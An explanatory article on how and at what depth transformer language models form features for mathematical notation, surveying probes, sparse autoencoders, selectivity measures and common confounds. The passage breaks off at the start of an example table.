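# At which layers language models form features for mathematical and symbolic notation

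## What is a feature for mathematical notation, and what does it mean for it to appear at a layer?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers (12 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 96 in its GPT-3). Each layer revises the list of numbers that represents each piece of text. The same layers process every kind of text, and nobody assigns particular ones to mathematics. Researchers have nevertheless found parts of these networks that respond to one kind of text and hardly at all to others. Some of these parts respond to formulas, and their depth in the stack is evidence about how much processing a formula needs before the network can distinguish it from prose, or treat two ways of writing it as equivalent.

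"Mathematical notation" loosely covers plain arithmetic such as `2 + 2`; LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `$x^2 + 1$` prints as x² + 1, with dollar signs marking the start and end of the formula; and formal proof languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. Program code is the closest comparison because it also has brackets, operators and strict syntax, but the same characters can have a different meaning there. For example, `x^2 + 1` can have its usual meaning in a Lean file, but x² + 1 is written `x**2 + 1` in Python. Python also accepts `x^2 + 1`, but it treats `^` as a bitwise exclusive-or and does the addition first, so the result is the exclusive-or of x and 3.

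Even separating notation from prose is hard to do exactly. *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (Di Nicco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses a test for LaTeX that is fast enough to run over a very large corpus. The test is a search pattern with four alternatives: a backslash followed by letters, as in `\frac`; a caret, underscore or brace; letters followed by digits or underscores; and digits followed by letters. The pattern matches `x^2 + 1` because of the caret, but it misses `2 + 2` and wrongly matches the "3rd" in "3rd floor". It relies only on characters, and a network could in principle pick up the same clues with almost no processing.

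### One formula on its way through a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, groups of digits or single symbols. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens, and different tokenizers split formulas differently. *TokSuite* (2025), a benchmark with fourteen models built to isolate the effect of the tokenizer, includes the unit `$m^3$`. The tokenizers of two widely used open models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3, split it into `$m`, `^`, `3` and `$`. Among older multilingual models, BLOOM's tokenizer keeps `^3` in one piece, and XGLM's makes every character its own token. Adding braces changes the tokens again, even though the formula looks the same when printed. Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits `$m^{3}$` into `$m`, `^{`, `3` and `}$`. All fourteen models connected the plain `m^3` with volume, but only eight did so for `$m^3$` and two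 for the version with braces. These counts come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem without measuring it, but they suggest that a feature for the caret in one model may have no exact counterpart in another model whose tokenizer never produces a lone caret in that spot.

If each character is its own token and spaces are ignored, `$x^2 + 1$` is seven tokens: `$`, `x`, `^`, `2`, `+`, `1`, `$`. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. This embedding is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 2-7B. At this point, apart from any information about position, the vector for `^` is the same in a formula as in a program.

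*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer computes its output from this vector and adds the result back to it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and at position *i* each head takes a value vector $v_j$ from every position *j* up to and including *i*, forms the weighted sum

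$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

and adds a linear transformation of $r_i$ to the stream at *i*. The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the contents of both positions. At `2`, a head might put most of its weight on `^`, and the stream at `2` would then hold a trace of the caret next door. Language models of this type attend only backwards, which matters a good deal for formulas. The vector at `x` contains nothing about the square, in any layer, because the square comes later. The earliest position that could represent the whole of x² + 1 is `1`.

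The feed-forward block transforms each position by itself. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write its effect on the stream *h* at token *t* and layer ℓ as

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here γ normalises the incoming vector, $W_{\text{fc}}$ maps it to a larger set of hidden units, σ is a nonlinear function that sets units with negative input to roughly zero, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps the result back to a vector of the stream's size. The two *b* terms are constants. At `2`, such a block could respond to "the digit two" and "a caret just before it" occurring together, and add a vector that stands for "squared". The feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the model's parameters and, according to Gurnee and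 colleagues, do most of the feature extraction.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is one of those hidden units, with its value taken after σ. A direction is any fixed weighting of the numbers in an activation vector, and a neuron is the special case in which a single number has all the weight. A feature is a neuron, a direction or an entry in a learned dictionary that responds to a property of the text that a person would recognise. (The dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries.) A notation feature responds to mathematical or symbolic text but little to prose. The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory one and offered three working versions.

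If features are directions, an activation vector is a weighted sum of them. The stream at the caret might contain three parts of a "caret" direction and one part of an "inside a formula" direction, along with much else. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In the simplest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network had to fit five features into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were always active, but stored extra ones at an angle to each other when they were rarely active. This caused some interference, which a nonlinearity could partly filter out. Carets and backslashes are rare in ordinary text, so they look like good candidates for superposition.

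Superposition is one reason single neurons are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Several neurons together can still carry information that is unclear from any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked at three neurons in one early layer that all respond to the phrase "social security", though each also responds to its own mix of many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed.

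Even without superposition, a neuron can respond to several topics. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common situations, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that fires in two situations. Failing to find a neuron for the caret in some layer therefore does not show that the layer lacks a caret feature.

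### Symbols, contexts and meanings

Three kinds of notation feature could respond to the example formula. A symbol feature responds to particular tokens, such as `^`, wherever they occur. A context feature responds to most tokens in one kind of passage, so it would be active on the `x`, the `2` and the `+` of the formula but not on the x of "x-ray". A meaning feature responds to the same content however someone writes it, whether as `$x^2 + 1$`, as Python's `x**2 + 1` or as "x squared plus one". It should not respond to Python's `x^2 + 1`, although a symbol feature for the caret would.

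Real features come close to each type, though not always in mathematics. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes dictionary entries that respond only to apostrophes, or only to full stops. Neuronpedia, a public feature catalogue, lists an entry at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B labelled as notation symbols and LaTeX tokens within equations. A language model wrote that label from examples of strong activation, so it may be inaccurate. The best examples of meaning features come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to one concept across several languages. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone. They studied only the middle layer, so their results don't show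 where such features begin.

The types overlap. The apostrophe feature does not respond to all apostrophes. *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature that responds to the dollar sign that opens a LaTeX formula but not the one that closes it. Both are the same character, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. In one example, removing an earlier closing dollar sign cut the feature's activation from 5 to 3.5. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", with separate ones for mathematics and physics. Sorting notation features by the tokens that activate them most will therefore misclassify some context-dependent features as symbol features.

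The three types of feature should appear at different depths because they need different amounts of computation. A symbol's identity is in the embedding before any layer runs. Context requires at least one round of attention, since a lone `2` looks the same in a formula and in a date. Meaning requires the network to gather and combine the parts of an expression, probably more than once for anything longer than x². In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer run in parallel, so the feed-forward neurons of layer 0 depend only on the current token and cannot be context neurons. In models that run attention first, layer 0 could already contain context neurons.

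*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the features dominated by a single token in GPT-2 Small are in layer 0, before attention has moved information between tokens. This is expected, because little besides the token's identity is available at that point. In Gemma-2-2B, these features are spread across more layers. The search included only complete words preceded by a space, which excludes the caret in `x^2`, so the 91% figure supports early features for mathematical symbols only indirectly.

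The nearest evidence on how models combine parts comes from words. In *detokenization*, early layers join token fragments into larger units. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis about the first stage of a model's work. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split English words artificially and located the joining in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. It spanned one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, which most recent models use, and five to ten in models with learned absolute encodings. These numbers may not carry over to formulas, because joining `ta` and `ble` recovers a word already in the vocabulary, whereas x² + 1 is a new combination with its own structure.

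All of this sets only a minimum depth. A network may form a context feature well after the first layer that could support one. Representations of symbols can also appear again near the last layer, where the model prepares its prediction. After `$x`, for example, a late layer may represent a caret as the likely next token.

Features emerge over layers within a single pass of a trained model over a text, whereas they emerge during training as the weights change. Features can appear suddenly during training too, and Elhage and colleagues saw abrupt jumps in their toy networks. A feature that forms late in training may still sit in an early layer. Gurnee and colleagues also describe features that emerge with scale, meaning that single neurons for them exist only in larger models.

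### Readable, built and used

Even within one forward pass, "the feature appears at layer 10" can mean three things. A property is readable at a layer if a probe (a simple classifier) or a dictionary entry can recover it from the activations there. A layer builds the property if it computes the property and adds it to the residual stream. A layer uses the property if removing the property from the layer's input changes its output.

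A probe can read a feature at layers well after the one that built it because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the residual stream until some layer deletes it. A vector for "squared" that layer 2 adds may be just as readable at layer 20. The peak layer, where a probe works best, may only be where other information interferes least. Even the onset layer, the first where a probe passes a threshold, depends on the probe and the threshold.

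To find where a model combines word fragments, Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2-7B on `po`+`or`, which it joins well into "poor", and on `err`+`or`, which it joins badly. They copied one component's output at the second fragment from the `po`+`or` run into the `err`+`or` run and checked whether the latter ended up representing "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap on average, and copying anything earlier had no effect. When the first fragment was the same and the second differed, as in "folder" and "food", attention accounted for 1% and the feed-forward block of layer 1 for 53%. Attention had carried information from the first fragment, and the feed-forward block had combined it with the second. On a slightly adapted measure, the attention effect was 6% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat", against 51% for split words. It is not known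 whether `^` and `2` behave like two halves of a word or like "the" and "cat", but finding out would help establish how early an exponent forms.

Busigin and Pinter also fitted a probe to the early layers to predict whether the joining would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 in running text, but it could not have identified which block did the joining.

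Showing that a model uses a feature requires another test. Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept is present when its feature is active from the claim that changing the feature changes what the model does. Cho and colleagues tested the second claim on single-token features by ablation, which sets one feature to zero. The model's score for that feature's token fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. Features for numbers and digits, the closest category to notation in their study, had larger effects than most. Removing one lowered the score by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

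A weak effect is harder to interpret, because the ablated feature may have been inactive or its neighbours may carry the same information. With one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time after the ablation, while features from two other families had no such backup on the same underlying model. The difference came from how researchers had trained the autoencoders.

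## How are such features found, and how are false ones ruled out?

Researchers search for notation features in two main ways. They can label text for a property such as "inside a formula" and train a probe to predict the label from the model's activations. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels and then work out what each entry in its dictionary responds to. Both methods produce many convincing but false candidates, so researchers spend much of their effort checking them.

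### Probes and control tasks

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model over labelled text, saves the activation vector *a* at each labelled token in one layer, and fits a classifier

$$\hat z = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot a + b)$$

whose output should be near 1 inside formulas and near 0 elsewhere. Only *w* and *b* change during training, and the model itself stays fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on text it has not seen and repeats the procedure at every layer.

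A probe can learn the task by itself. In early layers, the vector at `^` still identifies the token, so a probe can memorise that carets usually occur in formulas. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

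"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed here, with parts of speech as the real task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The control task also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first. The problem may be worse for mathematical symbols than for words, because a backslash or a caret is such a strong clue to its surroundings. A plot of raw accuracy for "inside a formula" could therefore peak at too early a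 layer.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of a baseline but objects that giving each word one fixed label removes ambiguity, so "love" is a noun or a verb in the control task, never both. For notation, this would remove the difference between the x in a formula and the x in "x-ray", which a context feature should capture. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the same formula for selectivity but treats a low score as inconclusive, not as proof that the property is absent.

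Another way to limit memorisation is to restrict the probe to a few neurons. The k-sparse probe of Gurnee and colleagues uses at most *k* neurons from a layer, so with *k* = 1 the task is to find the single best neuron. The search becomes hard for larger *k*, since a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.8 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then either solved for the best set exactly, which is feasible for small *k*, or retrained the probe repeatedly, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time.

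If three neurons together can detect a feature that one neuron can't, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features, with, for example, separate neurons for inline formulas, displayed equations and matrices. In a union, usually only one of the neurons is active on a given example, so checking which neurons fire together helps to tell the two cases apart.

The choice of negative examples matters as much as the probe. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians' names may find a neuron for people in general if the negatives are random tokens, because few random tokens are about people. Similarly, a probe for formulas with only ordinary prose as negatives could find a neuron for brackets or for program code.

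### Sparse autoencoders

For the activation vector *x* of one token at one layer, an SAE's encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild *x*:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The dictionary has many more entries than $x$ has numbers, and each entry $i$ has its own direction $d_i$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Training needs no labels, so whether any entry responds to formulas depends on the activations and the training settings.

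The original SAEs used ReLU for σ, which turns negative values into zero, and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty also shrinks the activations that should stay. Their TopK rule drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each entry its own learned threshold. Their JumpReLU rule leaves a value unchanged above the threshold and sets it to zero below, and the training loss penalises the number of active entries:

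$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & z > \theta \\ 0 & z \le \theta \end{cases} \qquad\qquad L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Suppose the encoder produces 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 before the activation function σ. ReLU keeps the first three, although the 0.4 may be noise from an entry whose feature is absent. Subtracting 1 from every value before the ReLU would remove the 0.4, but would also reduce the 5 and the 3 to 4 and 2. TopK with *k* = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 both return 5 and 3. On a token where only one entry is relevant, TopK still keeps two, while JumpReLU can keep just one. Whether a notation feature counts as active on a borderline token therefore depends partly on the activation function.

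Many entries can also stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of entries without countermeasures. With countermeasures, it happened to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries and was trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. They placed it five sixths of the way through the network, and used layer 8 for GPT-2 Small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose layers 9, 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A feature may therefore go unreported in an early layer only because nobody trained an SAE there.

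### Labels written by language models

The entries of a trained SAE are numbered but unlabelled. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label them. A researcher runs a large corpus through the model, collects the passages that activate an entry most, and summarises what they share, usually with a language model. Alternatively, the researcher can compute which output words the entry's direction makes more likely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores labels with a test called fuzzing, in which a second model receives the label and five passages with some tokens marked, and judges for each passage whether the marked tokens fit the label.

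These labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" can score well because it covers every case in which the feature fires, even though the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. Similarly, "mathematical symbols" could be too broad a label for a feature that responds only to closing dollar signs.

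Labels also vary with the model that writes them. For one entry at layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows the label "mathematical symbols and equations" from GPT-3.5-turbo and "mathematical symbols and notation related to statistical concepts" from GPT-4o-mini. Some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its label described researchers' names. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Searching labels for the word "mathematical" can therefore miss notation features as well as return false ones.

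A neuron's strongest activations can differ from its typical ones. Gurnee and colleagues ran a small Pythia model over 10 billion tokens and examined one neuron with many unrelated triggers. Of its 20 strongest activations, 16 came from German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who labelled the neuron from those 20 would have missed nearly all of its other triggers.

Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such labels describe when a feature is active but not what it changes. They used the model's weights to identify which input tokens activate a feature and which output tokens it promotes. They ablated features whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group, and compared each with another feature of matched size active at the same position. The coherent feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer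 and model. This is good evidence for features tied to particular tokens, but the method would help less with an "inside a formula" feature that changes attention in the next layer without promoting any one symbol.

### Measuring selectivity

Suppose a feature fires on 8 of 10 formulas and on 3 of 60 other texts. The 8 are true positives (TP), the 3 are false positives (FP), and the 2 formulas it missed are false negatives (FN). The standard measures are

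$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is 8/11, recall is 8/10, and F1 is about 0.76. Gurnee and colleagues compare precision and recall for clues about what a neuron represents. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as exponents when the label is "formula".

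*a black box made less opaque part 1*, a LessWrong post that applies SAEs to GPT-2 Small, uses a simpler count:

$$\text{score} = n_{\text{inside}} - n_{\text{outside}}$$

A feature's score for a category is the number of texts in the category on which its activation reaches 5.0, minus the number of texts outside the category on which it does. The example feature reaches 5.0 on 8 texts inside the category and 3 outside, so its score is 8 − 3 = 5.

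Cohen's *d* uses the strength of the activations. It divides the difference between the two mean activations by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{in}} - \bar a_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{in}}-1)s_{\text{in}}^2 + (n_{\text{out}}-1)s_{\text{out}}^2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}-2}}$$

Some of these measures change a great deal with the size of the comparison set. If the same feature fires on other texts at the same rate of 5%, but there are 600 of them, it fires on 30:

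| Measure | 10 formulas, 60 other texts | 10 formulas, 600 other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Count score | 5 | −22 |
| Cohen's *d* (activation taken as 1 or 0) | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The feature is the same in both columns, so count scores are only comparable between features tested on the same texts. Dividing each count by the number of texts solves this problem, because the difference in rates is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in both columns.

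A feature's score also depends on what is in the comparison set. *A black box made less opaque part 2* adds matched pairs such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three", and excludes other forms of the same topic from the comparison set. A feature for symbolic arithmetic is therefore not penalized for also firing on arithmetic in words. This is reasonable in a search for mathematics features, but it means that a high score does not show that the feature is specific to notation.

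The fixed threshold of 5.0 makes layers hard to compare. According to the first post, activations were roughly two to three times as high in layer 11 as in layer 6, so a feature could pass the threshold only in the later layer without having become any more selective. The author calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary but expects it to do no harm, because it is the same for all features and categories.

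A feature can also score well despite many false positives if the test set contains too few of the inputs that wrongly activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but by raw count, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section titles, which are rare among random tokens and so barely affected the score.

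### Averaging and padding

To compare whole texts, a researcher needs one number per feature per text, usually an average over tokens. The averaging has to come after the SAE encodes each token, because the encoder is not linear. Suppose a text has two tokens, and one dictionary entry receives +6 at the first and −6 at the second, before the ReLU. The ReLU outputs are 6 and 0, with a mean of 3. If the researcher averages the model's activations first, the entry receives 0 and the ReLU returns 0, so a feature that was strongly active on half the text disappears. With ReLU, this mistake can only lower a feature's value, but with JumpReLU it can also raise the value. If the threshold is 1, inputs of 1.8 and 0.6 give outputs of 1.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.9, but averaging first gives 1.2, which passes the threshold unchanged.

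Padding is a second source of error. Programs often process several texts at once and add filler tokens to make them equally long. If a feature has an activation of 8 on each of a formula's five tokens and 0 on 15 filler tokens, averaging over all 20 gives 2 instead of 8. Short formulas need the most padding, so their averages fall the most.

*A black box made less opaque part 1* describes how its results changed after both errors were fixed in early drafts. The post covers seven kinds of text, including mathematics and Python, at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. With padding excluded, five of the seven had a specialised feature at layer 6, and all seven had one by layer 11. With the averaging also moved to after the encoding, all seven had one from layer 6 onwards. The averaging mistake had therefore made the features for two kinds of text seem to appear later than they did.

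Using the highest activation in each text instead of the mean avoids most of the dilution from padding. But a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire, so the texts should have similar lengths.

### Words, length, source and position

Even a correctly calculated comparison can mislead if the two sets of text differ in more than the property of interest. Formulas contain particular tokens and tend to be short. They often come from scientific papers, so a feature for academic writing could be mistaken for a formula feature in a test that compares formulas with news stories. A fairer test would also include prose from the same papers. Formulas may also cluster at certain points in a worked solution, such as the final answer.

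Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how far individual words explain features that seem to represent reasoning. They compared SAE activations on worked reasoning, including solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, with activations on general web text, all cut into chunks of 64 tokens. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text, for example three single tokens or two pairs. They counted a feature as at least weakly driven by tokens if this raised its activation significantly, with a *d* of at least 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the features met this standard across the combinations.

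For the rest, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature responded to and to write counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The standard is demanding, since a determined search may also find exceptions to a useful feature, and the results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features at once.

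Inserting tokens into text can sort notation features as well as rule out false ones. If a supposed reasoning feature fires because someone inserted the word "wait", it is not a reasoning feature. A feature that fires because someone inserted a caret may still be a good symbol feature, but that evidence doesn't justify calling it a context feature for formulas.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SAEs may favour simple cues. They model the activation on reasoning text as one fixed cue plus variation spread across many directions. Sparse coding with a penalty on the sum of the activations easily retains the cue, but the expected strength of the variation it recovers falls exponentially with the number of directions. A caret is a fixed cue, while the idea of squaring can be written in many ways. If their model is roughly right, SAEs should find symbol features more readily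 than meaning features, even where both are present.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, examined length and position. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores each answer with a reward. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on the activations these answers produced in layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for distinct ones. The score was 0.005 with all the entries, and rose to 0.79 after they kept only the entries that best distinguished the groups and projected these into a low-dimensional map.

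These features may not reflect good reasoning, because the good and bad answers also differed in form. The good answers had a median of 1,211 words and the bad ones 453. A boxed final answer (`\boxed{}` in LaTeX) appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers. One that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section reached 0.70, though with a wide spread of ±0.20. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether an answer was complete. A standard SAE trained on ordinary text failed to separate the groups even after the same kind of selection, with a silhouette score of 0.02.

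One of the selected entries responds to symbolic mathematics, including "matrix", "theta" and digits. It may well be a real notation feature, but its selection shows only that its activation differed between the two groups. That difference could arise simply because complete solutions contain more notation.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar spurious matches in other datasets. An entry labelled as strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Another, which fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers read the activations at the last token, which was more often a full stop in that dataset's AI texts and a space in its human texts.

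### Do sparse autoencoders improve on simple probes?

If SAEs isolate the features that a model really has, classifiers built on them should do well, especially when there is little training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They built probes on the 16 or 128 SAE entries that differed most between the classes, and compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression. To simulate a realistic choice, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average test performance. They did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some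 of the training labels were wrong.

Earlier work from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. It used the highest activation over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues initially used only the last token. This difference matters for notation because formulas span several tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the maximum, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also learn which tokens to weight.

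Gao and colleagues reported that their SAEs did better than the raw residual stream on 61 tasks, but they compared the best single SAE entry with the best single coordinate of the activation vector. A direction in the residual stream normally involves many coordinates, so this was a much weaker baseline than a probe trained on the whole vector. SAE entries are better units than individual coordinates, but such a probe usually classifies better than a handful of entries.

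When labelled formulas are available, an ordinary probe is therefore the stronger test of whether a layer contains the property. SAEs remain useful for finding distinctions that nobody thought to label, such as the one between opening and closing dollar signs. The features they find are still hypotheses, however, and SAEs trained on random networks can also produce interpretable ones.

An SAE can also reconstruct its data well without finding the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with a known set of features, some of which occurred only together with others. In 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but never recovered the full set. The median similarity between a learned direction and the known feature it best matched was 0.5–0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical;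 recovery required 0.95. The runs covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, and features in real activations may be easier or harder to recover.

### How dictionary size affects the count

Counting the notation features found in each layer doesn't reliably show which layer has the most, because the researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this number is separate from the unknown number of features in the model.

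Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of what a larger dictionary adds. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features, and order these by how often they occur. If $p_i$ is the probability that feature *i* is active, they prove that under certain conditions a well-trained dictionary with *m* entries recovers every feature for which

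$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where *C* is a constant and the sum runs over all the features rarer than the *m* most common. As *m* grows the sum shrinks, and rarer features pass the test. A caret feature might therefore be missing from a small dictionary and present in a large one, with no difference in the model.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger one, so larger dictionaries mostly kept the common features and added rarer ones. One entry in the small dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which had separate entries in the largest dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, so an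 SAE trained on web pages may contain fewer notation features than one trained on mathematics papers, even at the same layer of the same model. The experiments did not compare layers inside a text-generating model, so the exact percentages may not apply to such models.

A larger dictionary helps only if training can learn useful features for the added entries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that under ordinary training the average update to an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, the feature for a symbol that occurs once in 10,000 tokens gets an average update one hundredth the size of that for a symbol that occurs once in 100.

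The number of dictionary entries allowed to be active at once also matters. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) varied this number and the dictionary size separately. Raising the number of active entries from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average, while the averages for different dictionary sizes differed by at most about 1.9 points. Peng and colleagues found the opposite problem in small dictionaries with few active entries, where narrower versions of a broad feature could replace it. Allowing more active entries restored the broad feature. A setting that suits a general "inside a formula" feature may therefore work poorly for rare symbols.

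Finally, some dictionary entries are duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of 247 duplicates in ReLU dictionaries of about 3,000 entries for Pythia-160M, but only 15 with TopK at nearly the same sparsity. A count of notation features by layer is hard to interpret unless the dictionaries have the same size, activation rule, sparsity and training text. Even then, duplicates of a single feature can make a layer look rich in notation features.

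## How is the depth at which a feature appears measured?

Training a probe at every layer produces a curve of scores, which researchers often reduce to one number, the layer where the feature "emerges". Different ways of doing this can give answers that differ by nearly half the depth of the network. In an invented example, researchers test a probe for "inside a formula" at every second layer of a 12-layer model whose layers are numbered 0 to 11.

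| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
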